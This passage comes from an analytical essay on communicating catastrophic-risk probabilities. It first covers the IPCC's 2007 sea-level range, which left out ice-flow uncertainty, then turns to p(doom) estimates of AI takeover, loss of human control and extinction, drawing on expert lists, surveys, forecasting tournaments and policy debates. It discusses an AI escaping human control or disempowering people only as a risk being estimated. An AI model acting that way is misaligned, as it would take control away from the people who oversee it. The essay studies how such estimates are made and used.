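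The 2001 report's upper figure of 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about Greenland's ice flow, and the 2007 report's 59 cm did not. The 2007 authors told delegates in Paris that on a comparable basis the new central estimates were slightly higher than the old ones. Scientists had become less sure about the ice, but the published range had narrowed, partly because it left out that uncertainty. Many journalists and bloggers took the new range as good news, and Rahmstorf found articles announcing that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 to 59 cm, or even to 43.

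Oppenheimer told Peck (2007) that reporters and government officials saw the range and took it as "the full story". He gave the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of climate policy, who was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was not a serious problem. Hansen likewise complained that commentators used the range to dismiss anyone who expected metres of sea-level rise.

In *Effective media reporting of sea level rise projections* (Pielke 2011), Ursula Rick, Max Boykoff and Roger Pielke Jr. compared sea-level figures in seven leading American and British newspapers with the scientific literature from 1989 to 2009 and found the reporting generally consistent with the science. This is the best systematic evidence, and it counts against the idea that newspapers widely invented or distorted figures. It is weaker evidence about whether they omitted the caveat, because an article that printed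 only "18 to 59 cm" would presumably still match the IPCC's figures.

Some planners looked elsewhere for a figure. According to RealClimate, several US states, including California, were using projections by Rahmstorf and his colleagues for coastal planning by about 2010. A Dutch government commission on coastal defence also concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. Neither Hansen nor Oppenheimer named an official who built a sea wall too low because of the IPCC's 59 cm figure. The part of the substitution claim about readers finding their own figures holds up well here, but these planners got theirs from specialists, and those figures were higher than the IPCC's.

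Hansen offered a much higher figure. He supposed that the ice sheets would raise the sea by 1 cm in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every ten years. Over nine decades the rise in centimetres is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511,

or about 5 metres, half of it in the last decade. The answer depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the same sum would come to about 52 cm. Hansen admitted that he could not prove his choice, but he was confident that it was far better than assuming a steady rate. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that expert advice can be so hesitant that "other, overstated claims push it aside". Hansen's 5 metres is a candidate, since other scientists' estimates soon after the 2007 report went no higher than about 2 metres. He knew a great deal about climate, though,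 and he wasn't a glaciologist, as he had to concede in court.

Hansen had testified in a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. He said the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen could not do so on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations with glaciologists. Their public silence made his estimate look eccentric, and the lawyer used it as evidence that there was less to worry about. The silence did not decide the case, because the judge's ruling for California that December was about whether federal law overrode the state's rules.

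### Later estimates of the ice-sheet risk

The refusal helped direct research. The editorial *Antarctica and the IPCC* (2007) called the exclusion "a painful message" for Antarctic glaciologists, who now had to fill the gap. West Antarctic specialists met in Austin, Texas, to identify the obstacles to better predictions. Their statement, published by the International Polar Year programme, described surprisingly rapid changes in part of the ice sheet and cited the IPCC's inability to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

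Oppenheimer had suggested another remedy, elicitation, in which a small group of experts give their own probabilities under controlled conditions. In 2019 he and others, led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, published an elicitation for the ice sheets. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list it as an application of the Classical Model, in which the organizers first ask the experts questions whose answers can be checked, then give more weight to those who did well. For about 5°C of warming, the combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 51 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2°C, the median was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm.

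The median of 51 cm compares with roughly zero in the 2007 central estimate for the warmest scenario. The experts had twelve more years of observations, so the comparison does not prove that experts in 2007 would have given the same figure. The 2007 authors were right that nobody could give a precise figure, but a distribution this wide shows this more clearly than a constant 3 cm. The distribution is a set of judgments, and experts who answer checkable questions well may still misjudge how an ice sheet will behave at temperatures no glaciologist has observed.

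The IPCC eventually put ice flow back into its totals. In 2013 it gave a likely range of 52 to 98 cm by 2100 for its highest-emission scenario, and said that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise substantially higher, probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm for very high emissions, but could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because some ice-sheet processes were so poorly understood. It gave that outcome no probability, but reported it separately from the likely range, so a planner can decide whether a power station needs protection against it.

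### Climate sensitivity in 2013

The IPCC left out another figure in 2013, the best estimate of climate sensitivity, because different lines of evidence disagreed. In 2007 it had put this at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C. It still gave odds for the extremes, calling a value above 6°C "very unlikely".

US government economists still needed a central value for climate sensitivity. They were calculating the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and their models required a full probability distribution. They kept the one they had fitted to the 2007 report, with a median of 3°C. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies advised them not to change it merely to match the IPCC's new range. In 2021 the IPCC resumed giving a best estimate, again 3°C.

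People filled the gap with the experts' previous estimate of 3°C, which was also their next one. This seems to have done no harm. People who wanted a lower figure could choose one, such as the estimate of about 1.6°C that Curry and Nicholas Lewis published in 2014, but they could have done that even if the IPCC had printed 3°C.

The sea-level projections left a term out of a sum, as the imaginary agency did when it omitted loss of control from its 3% total. Readers couldn't see the omission when someone repeated the range without its label, whereas anyone who looked for a best estimate of climate sensitivity could see that there wasn't one. The 2007 report disclosed what it had left out. The column heading in its summary read "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and the text below warned that "larger values cannot be excluded". Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more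 likely to underestimate the climate response* reports that Susan Solomon, who co-chaired Working Group I, and others later cited this openness in the report's defence. The label was the same kind of precaution as the red ink on Kent's stockpile tables, and many readers evidently missed it.

The German delegation in Paris had proposed taking the 3 cm for ice flow out of the table and discussing it in the text, along with the possibility of 10 cm, 20 cm or more. The total would have been slightly lower, but readers would have known that it contained no allowance for faster ice flow. Nobody else supported the idea, and one reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart based on the same figures, shows the model range as a dark blue bar and extends it upwards in light blue for the poorly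 understood ice flow. Readers can see at a glance that part of the rise is more doubtful than the rest, but the light blue bar ends at a definite height, even though the IPCC had said that it could not give an upper bound.

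## Who supplies the figures for AI catastrophe

The 2007 sea-level report gave readers a single range that they could misread, whereas dozens of figures are available for the probability of an AI catastrophe, from zero to more than 99.9%. They come from people who build AI, their critics, investors, journalists and a live streamer. Because both experts and non-experts have given so many figures, it is possible to check whether non-experts give them because experts are silent, and how the two groups' figures compare.

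### What p(doom) measures

The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first person to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

People who use the term P(doom) disagree about what counts as doom. Some mean that everyone dies. Others include an AI takeover that leaves people alive, or any lasting loss of human control over the future. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* points out that preventing extinction and preventing disempowerment may require different measures. A commenter there adds that "the probability that we're doomed" could also mean the probability that catastrophe is already inevitable. An official would have to treat that figure differently, because no precaution could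 prevent an inevitable catastrophe.

Estimates from Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, vary widely with the definition of catastrophe. In 2023 he put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. He put human extinction at about 20% and AI takeover at about 20%, and the two partly overlap. Lists of p(doom) values usually give the first figure, which is more than twice his figure for extinction.

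Figures also differ in what they assume. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that the term can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years, the chance that it does so within 80–200 years, or the chance that it does so shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any job a person can. If A stands for the arrival of AGI, and only AGI could cause the catastrophe, then

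p(doom) = p(A) × p(doom if A).

Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade and isn't conditional on what gets built. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gave a figure of 50% if someone creates superintelligence. The two may disagree less than it seems. Someone who shared Hubinger's 10% and thought superintelligence had a 25% chance of arriving in that decade would put the risk at 0.10/0.25 = 40% if it did arrive.

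### The names on the lists

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. In May 2026 the list included 22 named people, a few survey results and, for comparison, the odds of dying from Russian roulette or a shark attack. A larger list, which volunteers maintain online, had 39 names in early November 2026.

| Group | On PauseAI's list | On the larger list | Median on the larger list |
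|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and other computer scientists | 8 | 19 | 50% |
| Company heads, founders and investors | 6 | 9 | 15% |
| Forecasters | 3 | 2 | 7.5% and 75% |
| Politicians and officials | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Others (philosophers, journalists, campaigners and so on) | 4 | 8 | 10% |

The medians use the midpoint of any range. They leave out Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who have said only that the risk is above zero. Some people fit more than one group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, counts as a forecaster here, and the podcaster Lex Fridman, also a computer scientist, counts among the others. Moving both into the first group would not change its median of 50%. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, is the only official on either list, and neither list includes an elected politician.

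These lists are the main problem for the substitution claim in AI. Almost half the people on the larger list are AI researchers or computer scientists, and many of them gave their figures years ago. A journalist who says 5% today is adding to many existing expert figures, so expert silence is a poor explanation for the journalist's figure. The "others" also gave much lower figures than the researchers. If anyone on this list were leading readers to overestimate the danger, it would more likely be the experts.

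However, the figures vary more within each group than between the groups, so knowing that a figure comes from an AI researcher tells a reader almost nothing about its size. Researchers' figures range from about zero, from the software engineer Grady Booch, to at least 99.9%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Those from investors and founders range from 0% (Marc Andreessen) to 50% (Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI).

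### Where individual figures came from

It's hard to show that any of the non-specialists copied an expert. Fridman said 10% in June 2025 while interviewing Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The streamer Destiny gave 5% in February 2026 on Doom Debates, a show whose host presses guests for a number. The statistician Nate Silver published 5–10% in his newsletter. The philosopher Toby Ord gave 10% for the century to 2120 in his book *The Precipice*. Most of the non-specialists' figures are between 5% and 15%, close to well-known expert estimates, so some borrowing seems likely. But they could also have settled on 10% because it is a round number that lets them express worry without seeming hysterical.

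The experts' figures are not fully independent either. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Anyone who averages his 10–20% with those other people's figures counts their opinions twice. Bengio explained more of how he reached his 20%. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those gives at least 25%, so he must have allowed for something else that lowered the figure.

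The people who compile the lists sometimes supply figures themselves, which is the closest the AI case comes to fitting the substitution claim. Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, has declined to give an exact number but said that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. The larger list records this as less than 0.01%, and another writer converted it to less than 0.0001%. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which took its values from PauseAI's list, has LeCun at "a confident 0%". The differences between these small numbers can matter. If a catastrophe would cost 50,000 times as much as a precaution that would prevent it, the precaution is justified when the risk is above 0.002%. A risk of 0.01% would justify it, 0.0001% would not, and 0% would not justify spending anything on any precaution.

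Something similar happened to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming advanced AI arrived very soon. The larger list gives his p(doom) as 10–90%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on such lists, gives him 50%. If that figure comes from the same remark, a warning against confidence has become an estimate of even odds, much as Obama turned his advisers' disagreement into "fifty-fifty".

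### Surveys and tournaments up to 2023

The researchers on the lists are an unusual group because they were included for being well known and saying something quotable about doom. People who think the danger is negligible rarely give a number. Surveys, in which everyone answers the same question anonymously, produce much lower figures.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI in a summary written with the institute.

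| Event | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

A sample of the general public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, between the estimates of the two expert groups. The precaution with a 2% threshold is worth taking according to the AI experts' median but not the superforecasters', and the public's median is exactly at the threshold. Someone who used the public's figure because the AI experts had not given one would have been closer to those experts' view than someone who used the superforecasters' figure.

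The public's figures varied greatly with how the question was asked, though. When asked for the total risk of extinction as a percentage, people gave a median of 5%. When the question gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of a different survey notes that this result has appeared only once and expresses doubt that AI researchers who say 5% mean something minuscule. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat any lay median as a settled opinion.

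The experts disagreed even more than their medians suggest. On extinction by 2100, the highest answer from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. Estimates also depended on the assumptions. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. Under the same assumption, they put the risk by 2200 at 3%.

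The tournament paid people partly for predicting what other participants would say, because their forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked yet. Those who predicted others' answers best gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for the whole group. That fifth was only five people, and skill at guessing colleagues' opinions may have little to do with being right about AI.

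In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the most widely quoted survey. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw only one version.

| What might cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
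|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median answer was twice as high in the group asked only about loss of control. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as Friedman found when he asked officials about ISIS and Boko Haram. Even on the broader question, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A few very high answers pull the mean up to 16%, about three times the median of 5%, so a newspaper could accurately report either figure as the researchers' estimate.

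AI Impacts does not consider these forecasts very reliable, but it defends asking for them, arguing that policy will otherwise rest on the "unacknowledged guesses" of whoever has to decide. It also says the survey disproved a common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but has not published the results. In more recent studies, different people answered questions about different events, so these studies can't show whether AI researchers have changed their minds.

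One recent study of expert judgments about AI harm used a far lower bar than extinction. Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. According to a summary by the research team, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. If AI companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts saw a more than 10% chance of such an outcome within five years from 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent, and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be

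1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

They surely overlap, but their sum shows how much this differs from p(doom). The team also asked for probabilities under what MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls "pragmatic mitigations". Figures with and without mitigations are more useful to an official than p(doom), because they show how much precautions would lower the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 panel survey that also covered smaller events that are easier to check, such as losses from cybercrime and government restrictions on the release of an AI model. For many questions, the forecasters had to assume a particular speed of AI progress, so the institute could partly separate the risk of fast progress from the rest.

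In studies that do ask about extinction, the answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before a February 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. This is the best example of lay people giving a far higher figure than experts, but the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, they answered in broad bands, and their question added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI development. They also answered more than two years after the researchers did, when AI had advanced a great deal.

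The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) asked a question more useful for making decisions. It surveyed US national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. A majority thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

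Language models can now also supply figures. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models AI Impacts' first question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers mostly reflect what people have written and the choices developers made in training.

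These answers fit the substitution claim better than most of the human answers do. Almost 97% of the requests produced a usable answer, so a legislator's aide who gets no number from a witness can easily get one from a chatbot. That number would probably be about 10%, and asking a second chatbot would seem to confirm it. The aide might conclude that researchers agree, even though their answers vary five times as much as the chatbots' do. Nobody has yet documented an official doing this.

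### Researchers who don't answer

Few of the researchers who took the 2023 survey skipped the questions about extinction. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey reached the final page. AI Impacts calculated that even if all the missing answers came from the least worried people, the medians would still be 5%.

The researchers who never replied matter much more. According to AI Impacts, the invitation reached 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people responded, or 15%. On a question about "extremely bad" outcomes of human-level AI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. Let s be the share of non-respondents who would have given at least 5%. The share among everyone invited is then

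0.15 × 0.578 + 0.85 × s,

which falls below one half if s is less than about 49%. So if the silent researchers were moderately less worried than the ones who answered, the true median would be below 5%. By the same method, the median would rise to 10% or more if over 52% of the silent researchers would have given at least 10%. That would require a bigger difference, but it is possible.

Some evidence suggests that unworried researchers decline to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. People who work on AI safety, by contrast, are often keen to respond. But the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients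 had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which is AI Impacts' best evidence that the result was not produced by worried researchers responding at a higher rate.

Other nonresponse would instead lower the figure. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and, when they did, gave higher risks. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, about a 2021 survey of safety researchers, recalled an earlier questionnaire in which they had put 65% on things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their honest estimate but worried about making themselves or their community seem weird. Someone less candid might have given a lower number or left the survey.

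A larger and more recent survey, by a University College London team, questioned more than 4,000 researchers and found less concern. Ananya Karanam reports on it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, so an even larger share of those invited did not answer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. If so, the median of any survey depends partly on how many safety specialists answer it, and the right proportion isn't obvious. Specialists know the arguments best, but people who found the arguments unconvincing are unlikely to have become specialists.

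### The figures that officials and the news quote

News organizations mostly quote famous people. When Axios explained p(doom) in September 2026, it gave figures from Yampolskiy (99.99%), Elon Musk (about 20%), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (10–25%) and Hinton (10–20%). It also quoted LeCun, who said any estimate would be a wild guess but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton had likewise told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". The BBC reported on Hubinger's figure, and Slashdot relayed the report in *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Even Shendruk, who thinks the numbers are worthless, printed a table of figures from five well-known people, though she also charted the answers from the 2022 tournament.

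Axios included one set of survey results, a chart of the 272 experts' judgments with "dangerous AI capabilities" at the top, at 21.5%. Because the article was about how AI could kill everyone, a hurried reader could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of that happening by 2030. An outcome that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also have counted. In 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%.

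Legislators who quote a survey are much harder to find. At the New York hearing the figures came from individual former researchers, and the members of Congress who called for new rules in September were reacting to two employees of one company. Khan, the one official on the lists, gave a figure of her own. These people had expert numbers to choose from, so their choices are better evidence of what makes a number quotable than of expert silence. The median of 1,321 anonymous answers makes a weaker story than a named insider's warning about his own company's product.

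Campaigners quote both individual estimates and survey results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Bengio's 20% and Amodei's 10–25%. It also correctly reports that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. It could have quoted the median answer to the same question, 5%, or the finding that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

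## The arguments over giving a probability of AI catastrophe

Campaigners quote these figures to argue for restricting AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no government should accept the figures as a reason to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than they are, also objects to such probabilities, but for different reasons.

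Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to putting a probability on an event that can happen only once. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends the practice in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But they say nobody has given a good reason to believe any particular figure for extinction from AI. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. A forecaster could offer past cases, a model or a personal track record, but they argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

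### Past cases and models

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that choosing different drivers might change the result by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. People have proposed several reference classes for human extinction caused by AI, including the extinction of animal species and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

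Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class. She cited James Acton, who had written about nuclear risk for the site and thought that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today is about as hard as forecasting a current US election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still considers such forecasts worth trying, partly because they lead to narrower questions, such as how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would raise the odds of a nuclear attack.

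*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that reference classes are not a real problem, because any probability depends on how someone has classified the case. A man's chance of dying this year, for example, differs between a mortality table for all men and one for smokers. But the tables for a driver or a smoker give answers within a fairly narrow range. Someone who compares AI with earlier software will put the chance of extinction near zero, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans among less intelligent species will put it very high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between AI and car insurance is one of degree, but it is large enough to leave an official with no idea which answer to use.

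A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Some AI researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than those behind the asteroid models, and they point out that such models don't address loss of control. They also read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation about what a powerful AI might do, but no quantitative models of it.

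Hickman thinks a solid case for a very unlikely disaster may be less useful to a government than a rich collection of speculative cases for a bigger one. A government that prepared only for disasters it could model would spend too much on asteroids, so this is a good argument against ignoring AI risk just because nobody can model it. But it doesn't make a 10% estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe more accurate.

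Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that much evidence could change a forecaster's mind about AI, because few participants in the tournament had changed theirs. This was easier to believe in 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how far AI had advanced in one year in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research. These advances should affect anyone's estimate of how soon very powerful AI will exist, but they are weaker evidence about whether people could control it.

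### Checking forecasters on rare events

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still deserve trust if her earlier estimates were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill in one field may not carry over to another. Few people would believe someone who had correctly predicted many elections and then announced that aliens would land within a year.

They also argue that the usual scores barely punish anyone for exaggerating rare risks. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and let ε be G's floor of 0.01. On events below the floor, G's penalty under the Brier score averages ε²/3. Only a fraction ε of all events are that unlikely, so his average penalty per event is

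ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Luck affects the scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if F and G answered different sets of questions, each would need to answer about a trillion for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

The trillion is so large partly because they mix the rare events with a great many ordinary ones. Someone who suspected G of exaggerating could look only at events that he put at 1%. Suppose he did so for 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of that would be

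0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A few hundred forecasts could therefore expose a large exaggeration. Forecasts of human extinction from AI can't be tested this way, because there aren't 300 comparable events to test them on. A forecaster who is reliable about dam failures and coups may also be unreliable about AI.

Hickman would judge forecasters by their record on nearer-term questions about AI. She argues that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, people should be slower to believe him when he calls it all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, and that a good record on those is evidence of skill at predicting progress. But someone who correctly predicted how quickly AI would learn to program may have no special insight into whether it will kill anyone.

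She also values numbers for tracking changes in opinion. In December 2021 Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, and it rose to 70% overnight on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. On 28 January President Joe Biden had called an invasion a "distinct possibility", almost the same as a phrase Kent disliked. A reader could see the odds rising on Metaculus, but would have struggled to see the rise from Biden's phrase and the conflicting headlines of those weeks. But the question closed within about a year, so the example supports numerical forecasts of wars better than numerical forecasts of extinction.

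### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept an estimate from a forecaster who couldn't explain it, even if she had a good record. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. Companies and researchers who would lose from the ban are entitled to an explanation, and an expert's hunch is not an explanation, whether she describes the risk as 10% or as "serious".

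Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think the figures give officials a clear idea of the risk. Lina Khan called herself an optimist when she gave her p(doom) as 15%, but they would reserve that word for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again. Axios found a similar gap in September 2026. People inside an AI company can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

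Hickman replies that words are worse than numbers, and the experiments on "likely" and "unlikely" mostly support her. She objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's own use of "negligible", which is a little unfair, because they used it only to say that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible. Her objection to their conclusion is stronger. They write that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, and she asks how much the restrictions would increase it.

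One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked how they could be so confident about this after arguing that nobody can estimate the risk. That argument would rule out an estimate of 0.01% as well as one of 10%, and the reader wanted policies that would also help if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote that they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so they discuss why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. A government can reasonably adopt that rule, but adopting it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be true. The rule also neglects people who never agreed to let anyone build superintelligence and who might want a justification for being exposed to the risk.

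In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor still considered cost-benefit analysis with these probabilities unworkable. They added that nobody can reliably estimate the effects of the policies either, or even say whether some would raise or lower the risk. They want officials to choose policies that will help, or at least do no harm, whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or an uncontrollable superintelligence, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report harmful incidents. Lempert and colleagues proposed a similar approach for climate policy. People with very different estimates of the risk could support such policies.

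Not every policy is like that, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They think that releasing models openly would prevent a few companies from controlling AI and would help people defend themselves against misuse. It could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Some invented figures show why an official would then need at least a rough probability. Suppose a ban on open models would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if uncontrollable superintelligence is coming, and raise it by 0.5 points if AI is an ordinary technology. If w is the probability that superintelligence is coming, the ban reduces the overall risk when

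4w > 0.5(1 − w), or equivalently w > 1/9.

An official who opposes the ban because he thinks it would make catastrophe more likely is assuming w is below about 11%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now and stay ready to change course. They could defend this on grounds of freedom alone, but to defend it as a way to reduce risk, they would need some view about w.

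### Yudkowsky's objections

In a 2008 essay, *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers," meaning that people should not turn a gut feeling into a numerical probability. At a conference on global catastrophes, a speaker had argued against switching on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The speaker estimated a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that the physicists' safety argument contained an error, and a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if so. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least one in a million, which, with nearly seven billion people alive at the time, is an expected loss of at least almost 7,000 lives.

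Yudkowsky would have accepted the same argument in words, since physicists do make mistakes. He disliked the authority that the invented numbers gave it. They also made it seem that another safety paper might lower the risk enough to go ahead, although the speaker could have said that any paper might contain an error. He wanted people to debate instead whether to adopt a general rule banning every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe with certainty.

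He conceded that putting numbers on gut feelings can help people notice when their beliefs conflict, as two of his own did. A machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him much more than the collider did, yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He left the conflict unresolved because changing one belief merely to match another might make both less accurate. He accepted well-founded probabilities and thought any numerical basis was probably better than a vague feeling.

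Superforecasters have since given some reason to doubt his rule, because they rely heavily on judgment and their percentages are quite accurate on tournament questions that close within months. But his warning that the brain is poorly calibrated fits Friedman's surveys of NATO officials, who were right only 57% of the time when they said they were 90% sure. An AI researcher who gives a p(doom) could resemble either group, and no one can check which group it is.

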